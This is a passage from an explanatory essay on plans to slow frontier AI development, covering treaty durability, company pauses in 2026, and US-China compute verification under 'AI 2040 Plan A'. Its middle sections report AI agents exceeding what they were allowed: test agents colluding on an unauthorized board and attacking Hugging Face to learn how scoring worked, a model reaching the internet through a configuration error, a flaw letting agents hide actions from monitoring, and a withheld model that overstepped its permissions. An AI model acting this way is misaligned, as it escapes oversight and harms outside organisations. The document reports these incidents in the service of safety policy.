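Alexander's examples are nuclear agreements. START and its successor New START limited American and Russian weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 amid the war in Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) reports that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, after President Trump declined President Putin's proposal to keep its central limits for another year. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years by Alexander's count. Chatham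 House's *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026) describes how the United States and Russia have both ignored, suspended, left or violated a wide range of arms control treaties over the past 20 years.

If an AI agreement has the same chance *c* of breaking down every year, it survives *n* years with probability (1 − *c*)^*n*. If that chance were 5% a year, the agreement would have about a 60% chance of lasting ten years. At 10% a year, it would have about a 35% chance.

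| Assumed yearly chance of breakdown | Survives 3 years | Survives 10 years | Survives 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 61% |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 8% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 0.5% |

These rates are for illustration only. A steady 5% a year gives an average life of 20 years and 10% gives ten. The treaties above lasted from about two years to a few decades, so neither rate is absurd. But a list of treaties that ended makes agreements look more fragile than they are, since it omits those still in force, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention. Kokotajlo also points out that nuclear weapons are far less dangerous to their owner than uncontrolled AI would be, which gives each side a reason to keep the deal. However, a government that secretly built a superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, which few violations of a nuclear treaty offer.

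A plan that needs ten years is therefore a serious gamble at either of the higher rates, though it may still be the best one available. The timing of the benefits also matters. Plan A would produce safety research and safer AI systems along the way, so if the plan collapsed in year eight, the first seven years would not be wasted unless everything depended on a result that was still missing.

A plan that needs the agreement to last fifty years has almost no chance at those rates. For the same 60% chance of lasting that long, the agreement's yearly risk of failure would have to be only about 1%. Its supporters would have to explain why it would last so much longer than most treaties between rivals, or expect governments to replace it whenever it fails.

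The historical record is discouraging for any plan that assumes another treaty will follow the first. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. They counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. In their view, such agreements need some mutual trust at a moment when both sides feel highly vulnerable, and these conditions are hard to produce on demand. Their count does not show how often agreements break down per year, but it does show that decades can pass with few new verified ones.

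Cheating also limits how long an agreement can delay the danger. A government might run a *covert project*, a hidden AI programme that breaches the agreement. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing AI chips, leaving 1.5% that such a project might use. The team calculates that with so little compute, the project would need, in Alexander's words, "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion. An agreement that lasted much longer than that would give the project time to catch up.

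Even if neither side cheats on an agreement, technology keeps improving. An AI that needs a data centre the size of a city today may later need only the kind of hardware a university owns. Inspectors could not find every such machine, so neither side could trust the agreement any longer. This is Yudkowsky's argument that weaker and weaker actors become able to build something lethal, and it means a ban on large data centres gradually loses its effect. Alexander mentions easy ways to slow the process, but he thinks stopping it entirely might require authoritarian controls or slower economic growth overall.

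Alexander's last reason is that AI might help reduce other dangers, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and failing political institutions. Each year of delay lowers the risk from AI but leaves the world exposed to these dangers, and past some point another year adds more danger than it removes. He thinks this allows a delay of decades but not centuries. Of the four limits, this one restricts a ten-year plan the least, because he worries much less about these dangers than about a dangerous AI arriving within five years.

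The best length can also change during the delay. Kokotajlo says Plan A would let the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. Alexander adds that once people had AI systems they could justifiably trust to guard against war and cheating, waiting even until 2100 for superintelligence would be much less risky. *AI 2040* rejects Plan S largely on the grounds that a complete halt would probably be unstable, and Mowshowitz notes that the choice between Plan A and Plan S depends largely on how long a deal would hold.

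### What happens when the race restarts

Kokotajlo warns that if an agreement fails after several years, the race could resume with ten or a hundred times as much compute as before, so the intelligence explosion would go faster.

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, works out how much faster an intelligence explosion would be if Plan A broke down. The plan would hold back software at the edge of an explosion while letting the stock of compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes the explosion about five times faster, so a hundredfold increase would make it 25 times faster by 2033. By 2040 it would be roughly 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could then take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, or less than a day in 2040. More projects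 would also have enough compute to start one, and a government or company that cheated could immediately use algorithms that had been published but forbidden. Each government might be tempted to break the deal before somebody else did.

Whether this makes the delay a mistake depends on how dangerous the original race was. Suppose, again for illustration, that the agreement has a 60% chance of lasting until the work is finished, and that catastrophe then has a 5% chance. If the race without any delay carries a 50% risk, the delay is worthwhile even if a breakdown always ends in catastrophe, because the total risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 100%, or 43%. But if the original risk is only 10%, the delay does net harm once the resumed race carries a risk above 17.5%. Davidson makes the same point with more extreme figures. If the ordinary race is 99% likely to cause extinction, a faster one can hardly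 be worse. But for someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects a shortage of compute to prevent an explosion, the extra hardware could create a new danger.

*AI 2040* proposes making the progress reversible by letting each side destroy the data centres its rival has built since the deal. Davidson doubts that governments would carry this out. He suggests they first stop the growth of computing hardware and let AI improve slowly through better software, so that less compute would be available for a race if the deal failed. This approach has drawbacks too, because new algorithms leak to covert projects more easily than chips do, and it may lead sooner to systems that reason in a form people can't read. Davidson is unsure which route is safer but leans towards starting with software, because governments could add hardware later but would find it very hard to give up data centres and chip factories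 they had already built.

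## Can companies, or one country, slow down alone?

The simplest way to buy time is for the leader to slow down alone, which needs no treaty. Under either version of Plan C, the leader uses its lead to work on safety and returns to full speed before the next builder catches up. The plan does well on the test of provocation because rivals have little to fear from a competitor that slows down, and a company that restrains only itself needs nobody else's consent. But everyone else keeps building, so the delay can last no longer than the leader's head start.

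### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose the leader is *g* months ahead and continues at a fraction *s* of full speed, while the follower keeps going at full speed. The follower draws level after

*g* / (1 − *s*)

months. A leader that stops completely uses up an eight-month lead in eight months. At half speed the lead lasts 16 months, but in that time the leader makes eight months' worth of progress, so in both cases it has delayed its own work by eight months. Slowing down therefore buys no more time than stopping, though it lets the leader choose when to spend it.

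Estimates of *g* are small. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, and seldom more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the raw American lead at 4–8 months. It adds that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of their progress comes from American models and algorithms. Together, these two figures imply that without new American results, Chinese developers would advance at one-third to two-thirds of their present speed.

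| Who slows down | Next builder | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| One US company | Another US company | A few months |
| All US companies | Chinese companies at their present speed | 4–12 months |
| All US companies | Chinese companies without new American results | About 12 months |

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another group of followers. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reports Xiaomi's own figure of 46.3 points for its best open model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the top score that month, 58. Points on the index don't convert into months, but Chinese companies make the strongest open models, so the estimates for China are a reasonable guide to how far open models lag. But nobody can recall an open model after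 its release, and a promise by the leading companies does not bind the people who download it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is more hopeful than Kokotajlo about what a short delay could achieve. He believes that "an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. But he estimates the United States' lead at no more than a year, so by acting alone it could gain at most the lower end of that range, and only by using up the whole lead. A government that kept four months in reserve, in case it had misjudged its rivals, would have eight months at best.

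The AI Futures Project uses illustrative numbers to show what a domestic slowdown might achieve. It supposes that, at full speed, AI would go from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at almost everything in 1.5 years, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Careful use of the American lead might reduce that chance to about 40%. The Project's members favour a domestic slowdown because it could reduce the risk, but they don't consider it sufficient because the remaining risk would still be high.

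### What the companies paused in 2026

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026 in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is consistent with the arithmetic above, since a company without a lead has no spare time in which to pause. But it also removes the pledge in a close race, when companies have the strongest reasons to take risks.

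The pauses that did follow came mostly after accidents. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they were not supposed to have. OpenAI believed it had isolated the agents from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Early accounts, including one from 80,000 Hours, said the agents were searching for the test's answer key, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

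OpenAI's first response was to stop some of its reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks and covered training aimed at deployment, while the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Less than a week later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

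A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI used the results to repair its defences.

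Outside reviewers found more problems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by the safety groups METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

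OpenAI also held back a finished model. On 28 September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October because, in tests, the model did not reliably stick to what it had permission to do. Withholding a release protects the public from that model and keeps its outputs from competitors, but it doesn't slow research on the next one. If the company still uses the withheld model internally, outsiders also know less about how far AI has advanced.

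Anthropic paused twice. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its post of 31 August, announced that the company had halted hacking tests by outside evaluators and stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In the autumn it postponed the *pretraining* of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training that anyone would need to run a copy. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

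| Pause | Trigger | Length | What stopped | What went on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face attack | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Reinforcement learning for deployment | Preparation of GPT-6 Astra's release |
| OpenAI, September | Model reached the internet | 11 days | Training, testing and tool use of top models | Security tests using AI agents |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Model exceeded its permissions in tests | Open-ended when reported | Public release | Sale of existing models |
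| Anthropic, August | Followed breaches during tests | Several weeks | Outside hacking tests, riskier training tasks | Other training |
| Anthropic, November | No incident; higher standards | At least six weeks | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale research |

Using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, found that the six-week November delay postpones dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, because researchers keep improving algorithms while the big training run waits. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The calculation also leaves out other steps that may matter more. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, was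 transferring more than 100 others, and had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

Short pauses suit security repairs, because engineers can find and fix a flaw within days, but alignment research has no clear end point. None of the training pauses in 2026 lasted longer than the few months that usually separate the American companies, so they don't show whether a company would keep waiting while a competitor overtook it.

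### Slowing down together

A company that expects its competitors to continue has reason to continue too, even if all of them would prefer to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. An agreement would change this incentive, because nobody loses ground when everyone slows down by the same amount.

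In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They warned that automated AI research could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace deliberately. They did not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. People who disagree about whether to slow down now could all sign a request for the means to do so later. This helps explain the number of signatures, but it also means the total doesn't show how many signatories want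 to slow down now.

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Two things changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a badly aligned swarm of agents might do. He feared that within 6–12 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet's computing. His plan has three steps:

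1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. This is a sensible start, since companies can't trust one another's promises until somebody can check them, but having evaluators observe the companies does not slow them down. The second step faces legal obstacles as well as competitive ones. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce.

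Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026). Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and cited Meta's decision to delay its own Muse model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). But a company delaying its own product does nothing about the race between companies. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed the remaining obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump.

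On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines the parties later set. By the end of 2026, each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By the end of January 2027, each would have minimum standards for internal controls and aim to have a board committee review its compliance. These measures could reveal dangerous practices sooner, but none limits how fast a company may improve its models.

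In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but asked for legislation. He wants regulators to be able to block dangerous training, and companies to wait 60–90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. The same day, Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with companies proving their safeguards before each new level.

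The agreement among executives had produced little law by then. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports no new legislation or real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. It also quotes David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on science and technology, calling Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones can't. The criticism is partly fair for audits with high fixed costs. It would largely not apply to a limit that covers only the few companies able to train the strongest models.

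### Rationing research

Kokotajlo suggests a rule that would have AI companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and development, one of the measures 80,000 Hours lists from his interview. Companies could keep selling their existing products, so they would lose less revenue than in a shutdown, while a smaller share of their chips would go to building stronger models.

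The AI Futures Project has a stricter, more detailed version. A company would devote at least 70% of its compute to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making its models more capable. Auditors with the same access as employees would check these shares. The company would be forbidden to pay customers to generate training data for it or to train new models on its records of customers' use, and the auditors would have to watch for both. Raising the customers' share to 100% would amount to a pause.

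The safety share is harder to police, because much research makes models both safer and more capable. The Project would make companies publish the code and results from that part of their compute, with a few exceptions. A company that used it to strengthen its models would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. But safety researchers need to study the newest systems, and a company may refuse to let them use secret methods in work it has to publish. The Project therefore suggests starting with a safety share of about 5%, to see whether the rule produces useful work.

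The Project acknowledges that fixed percentages also cause most of the delay while AI is still relatively weak, whereas time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help with the research. A fixed percentage also permits more research as a company buys more chips, since doubling its compute doubles the amount in its 20%.

An alternative is to limit which models may help with AI research. The Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, and Amodei's waiting period is a shorter version of this. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60–90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. If it kept this up during the period of fastest progress, the delays would be about two and four weeks respectively,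 far more than he expects from the postponed training run. All these estimates of delay are medians with wide uncertainty.

The US government could impose rules like these on every American company at once, which would remove the prisoner's dilemma among them, though not the one between countries. The Project thinks the government could begin with almost no preparation. Officials have already shown that they can hold back individual models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar abilities. IFP, a think tank, would apply restrictions only once automated AI research crosses a danger threshold. Companies would then have to move resources from that research to safety or to serving users.

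### Would China catch up?

Amodei rejects a halt mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants any slowdown to come with tighter limits on chip exports to China and better protection against model theft. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay broadly sympathetic to restraint, also says that one way restraint could do net harm is by giving ground to authoritarian governments. Rob Bensinger's warning that a careless project might overtake a careful one applies to countries too.

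Kokotajlo replies that slowing American companies also slows Chinese ones. Part of the reason is *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examines Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The number of exchanges shows a serious effort to copy, but not how much the copying improved the Chinese models. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping the copying.

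Anthropic itself attributes the closeness of Chinese models to talent, loopholes in export controls, and distillation. An American slowdown would not remove the talent or the loopholes. Distillation would not stop immediately either, because under the 80/20 rule companies would keep selling their existing models. Chinese developers would lose only the stronger models that American companies would otherwise have released. So the claim is plausible for progress beyond the present frontier, but weaker for the months in which a follower is closing the gap.

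Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that companies with less compute can keep pace only if new techniques help them much more than they help competitors with more. If a technique helps both equally, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold. This is a good reason to doubt that Chinese companies could overtake American ones that keep developing AI, but a weaker reason to think American companies would keep their lead if they stopped.

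The AI Futures Project's proposal would let American companies return to full speed if China came close to overtaking them. In the meantime, China might adopt similar rules for its own safety, and American regulators would gain experience they could use in a later agreement. The Project also argues that racing may not preserve the lead, since American companies can't yet keep a determined state from stealing their models. If a slower pace gave them time to improve their security, they could end up further ahead when the lead matters most.

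The plan to speed up again depends on knowing how close China is. Published Chinese models set a minimum for China's capabilities, but its government could keep its best model secret, and American officials might then resume too late. If they resumed early to allow for this, they would lose part of an already short delay.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and he criticises Amodei for seeming to believe that a domestic slowdown could achieve it. He wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would have them resume only if China were determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States looked for ways to hold China back.

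## Can the United States and China agree on a slowdown that each can check?

A slowdown that the United States and China agree on can last far longer than one the United States imposes on itself, because it doesn't use up the American lead. How long it lasts depends on whether both governments keep the agreement and whether each can tell if the other breaks it.

The most detailed plan for such an agreement is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes as basically an arms control deal. The two countries regulate frontier AI together, so each can take its time over safety without fearing that the other will neglect it. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the plan, according to *AI 2040 Plan A thread*. Greenblatt also wrote the separate list of Plans A to E, which helps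 explain why the two versions of Plan A are so alike. The terms below are the ones the AI Futures Project published in July 2026.

### The terms

In the scenario, a series of alarming new models in the late 2020s convinces the US government that it is losing control of events. The president proposes joint regulation to China, which accepts. The plan has six parts.

1. *Declare compute.* Each country publishes a list of its AI computing sites. Officials look for missing chips in the customer records of companies such as Nvidia, which designs them, and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures them.
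2. *Control new chips.* Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them. Both governments order these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and each sends inspectors to the other's factories.
3. *Move chips to audited data centres.* Nearly all chips, old and new, go to licensed sites that the other country's auditors can enter. The authors call these "whitesites".
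4. *Pause training.* Companies stop training new models but go on selling the ones they have.
5. *Resume in public, under a shared ceiling.* In the early 2030s the companies start training again, up to a limit on capability that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. They publish what happens in their training centres, including the design of each model and the methods they use to align it.
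6. *Stop at the level of top human experts.* In the mid-2030s both countries halt at AI systems about as able as the best people in each profession. These systems then work on alignment, and superintelligence and a handover of some government powers to AI follow in about 2040.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* has countries declare their compute and stop new training runs before they negotiate at length about what should follow. This order is sensible because companies would otherwise keep changing what the rules had to cover while negotiators were trying to settle them.

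Under the plan, Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other AI companies stay in business, regulated by their own governments rather than a world regulator. Other countries can join, and if they follow the rules they get data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. But in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes these members as observers who don't quite have a vote. He thinks their agreement isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI on its own. Not needing their agreement makes the plan easier to carry out, but the plan does less well on the test of consent. For example, the United States and China would decide who may buy Taiwan's most valuable export.

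The slowdown is also relative. In the scenario, the American economy grows by about 85% in a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. Governments limit growth to 100% a year by capping compute and letting countries trade their shares, because unequal growth could restart the contest. In Alexander's example, one economy grows by 150% a year and the other by 100%. After ten years, the first has grown about nine times as much as the second and could easily crush it.

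### How to check a data centre

The plan rests on compute because chips are much easier to watch than ideas. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that developers of frontier AI need computing power, which governments can control by tracking the hardware or building controls into it. Most of the chips are in data centres the size of small towns, which use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about 99% of AI compute is in large sites that countries could declare. Alexander puts the share of chips that officials could trace at 98.5%. That would leave 1.5% hidden instead of about 1%, which is half as much again.

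During the pause, once inspectors know where a data centre is, they need to tell whether its chips are training a model or doing *inference*, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets out a draft design for checking this.

- Taps on the network cables copy the data that passes between the machines.
- A small, simple device computes a *hash* of each record, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record. Inspectors keep the hashes, so the operator cannot rewrite the records later.
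- Inspectors choose some of the records at random.
- In a room with no connection to any network, separate computers repeat the declared calculation and compare the results.

The inspectors and the operator each have to trust only the few simple devices that compute hashes, compare results and limit what information leaves the room. They don't have to trust the same chips. The design also uses seals that show tampering, but does not rely on them alone.

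The check works because inference is repeatable. If an operator has declared a fixed model and fixed software, inspectors can reproduce any answer exactly from the user's input. Designers of such checks estimate that reproducing a million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) takes about two megabytes of input. A large training run would exceed the limits on data or computing by a factor of at least a million, so an operator couldn't disguise it as a few odd requests. Inspectors can then check a random sample of the records. If an operator falsified 1% of them, a sample of 500 would contain at least one false record more than 99% of the time. The check is reliable only if the taps capture everything, so inspectors also have to look for undeclared cables.

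According to Kokotajlo, the first set of monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. The money is a minor obstacle compared with the time. Alexander writes that the technology would take one or two years to get ready, and a president who wanted a deal during a crisis might not have that long. Until the equipment worked, inspectors would have to rely on cruder methods, such as switching off whole sites and monitoring their electricity use.

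Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also concludes that workable methods exist, but he thinks agreements that require inspecting AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe political difficulty, because governments are unlikely to give rivals that access. Plan A mostly avoids this problem because it controls the training of new models in large buildings. A drone could run a model below the ceiling, uninspected, without breaking the deal's main limit.

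### The project under the dam

In one branch of the scenario, China signs the deal but cheats by keeping back some chips and hiding an AI project under a hydroelectric dam. The authors assume the project has about 500,000 *H100-equivalents*, a unit based on Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. At the start of 2029 in the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents, and about half are used for AI research and development.

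The location makes sense because a large dam could power the site directly and the river could carry away the heat. Half a million real H100s, at 700 watts each, would draw 350 megawatts before cooling, though newer chips need less electricity for the same work. A site that bought this much from the public grid would appear in the grid's records.

The number of chips is plausible too. If China had about 33 million H100-equivalents, a sixth of the world's stock in the scenario, hiding 1.5% of them would give it half a million. The figures for smuggling are more worrying. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, was about a third of all the compute in China. Smugglers diverted these chips after the first sale, so Nvidia's customer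 records would not show where they went.

The figure of 98.5% could still be right. Chinese companies presumably bought most of the smuggled chips to use them, and a large data centre is hard to hide whether or not its chips are legal. By 2029 these chips would also be old and make up only about 0.3% of the world's compute. But the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is more than five times the bottom, so China's total stock is uncertain too. Inspectors who don't know how many chips a country has can't be sure they have found 98.5% of them.

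The hidden project could then get few replacement chips, because inspectors would be watching the chip factories. One reader of the analysis thought most such chips fail after about five years of use, while Alexander reports that the project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. It would also have to keep builders, engineers and guards quiet for all that time. If foreign intelligence services had an 11% chance of finding the project each year, they would have about a 70% chance of finding it within ten years.

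The main advantage of the project under the dam would be access to other people's research, because Plan A requires companies to publish how they train their models. This is one reason the plan limits algorithmic progress but lets compute grow, a choice that other writers dispute.

Plan A puts the chance that a covert project wins at under 10%. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* calls the model a current best guess and invites others to improve it. The estimate is most vulnerable to a discovery that makes superintelligence possible with very little hardware. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post raised this problem with a rival proposal, in which Chinese and American officials would sit in each other's laboratories but publish nothing. Both governments would learn of the discovery, and either could use it secretly. Plan A's publication rules could make the problem worse,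 since many others might also learn of the discovery.

### If cheating is easy, so is racing

Some critics think a hidden project could succeed much faster than the authors expect. Kokotajlo answers that if a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence quickly, the large open ones would reach it far sooner without a deal. Anyone worried about cheating therefore also has reason to worry about an unrestricted race.

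The Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster gives an idea of the difference. It implies that *R* times the compute makes the explosion about

*R*^0.7

times faster. The open projects together would have 100 million H100-equivalents for research, 200 times as many as the project under the dam, so they would be about 40 times faster. If the hidden project needed ten years, they would need three months. If it needed only one year, they would need nine days. These figures are too short for any single company, because several companies would share the chips. With a fifth of them, one company would still be about 13 times faster than the hidden project.

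The argument is sound, but it persuades only people who fear what their own side might build. An American official who trusts American AI and fears only China's would draw the opposite conclusion. The official would expect the United States to win a race because it has larger data centres, and would expect a deal to leave them idle while China cheated and caught up. Every doubt about inspection would then be a reason to refuse the deal. People who argue about chips and inspectors are therefore often disagreeing about whether a superintelligence built in a hurry would obey anyone.

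### Would both governments want it?

Alexander argues that China might accept because its leaders share some of Americans' worries about rapid change and loss of control, and because they are behind, so an enforced tie would be better for them than the likely result of a race. The United States would be giving up a lead, but Americans who want to remain a democracy have their own reason to want limits on AI. Kokotajlo argues that a president could not use nuclear weapons to become a dictator, but that a superintelligence would be useful in every kind of struggle, including domestic politics.

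The United States would have to open its data centres to Chinese auditors. In the Project's short scenarios for racing, burning the lead and sabotage, talks with China fail because Washington won't allow such audits. Companies that already accuse Chinese competitors of copying their models would find them hard to accept. Publishing all training research would make this somewhat easier, since there would be fewer secrets to steal.

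Kokotajlo's precedent is the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, rather than the nuclear treaties. The two countries had been close to enemies, and Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the American atomic bomb project during the alliance. American and Soviet staffs still planned the war together and exchanged supplies. Kokotajlo expects Plan A to work similarly, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. The alliance shows that suspicious governments can work together closely, but these two had a common enemy whose armies everyone could see. Many officials still doubt that AI is a comparable threat.

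The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo also expects a 15% chance of total catastrophe if it happens, so the chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe is only about 4–17%. Plan A therefore does poorly on attainability, but better than melting the world's GPUs, which Yudkowsky saw no realistic way of getting into a position to do.

### Richard Ngo's critique

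Richard Ngo, the AI researcher who debated pivotal acts with Yudkowsky in 2021, is the plan's most thorough critic. The AI Futures Project paid him to consult part-time on the scenario and asked him to publish his remaining objections, which he did in *Selective optimism: A critique of AI 2040* (2026).

Ngo first complains that the scenario is an optimistic forecast, rather than a plain forecast or a set of recommendations, so readers can't tell which events the authors want and which they merely expect. The scenario describes its slowdown as five centuries of scientific progress in five years, and he doubts that anyone really wants that. He had advised the authors to remove every date after the deal is signed, because the right pace will depend on research results and on what citizens vote for. But they put 2040 in the title. He worries that people will now treat that date as the cautious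 position and see anyone who wants to go more slowly as unrealistic.

Ngo's second objection is to the deal's premise that the two countries will race unless a fully verified treaty stops them. He expects AI to cause serious political trouble inside both countries well before superintelligence. In the United States, he points to Republicans' experience of censorship on social media and Democrats' fear of powerful technology entrepreneurs. In China, AI could help the Communist Party watch the population, but it could also give people new ways to express discontent, and Chinese leaders value stability highly. He thinks leaders in both countries may come to fear what AI does at home more than they fear each other. In that case, talk of an inevitable race could help cause one. Ngo compares such talk to the mathematician John von Neumann's case for a preemptive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union,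 which seemed to show that the two powers could not coexist, although they did.

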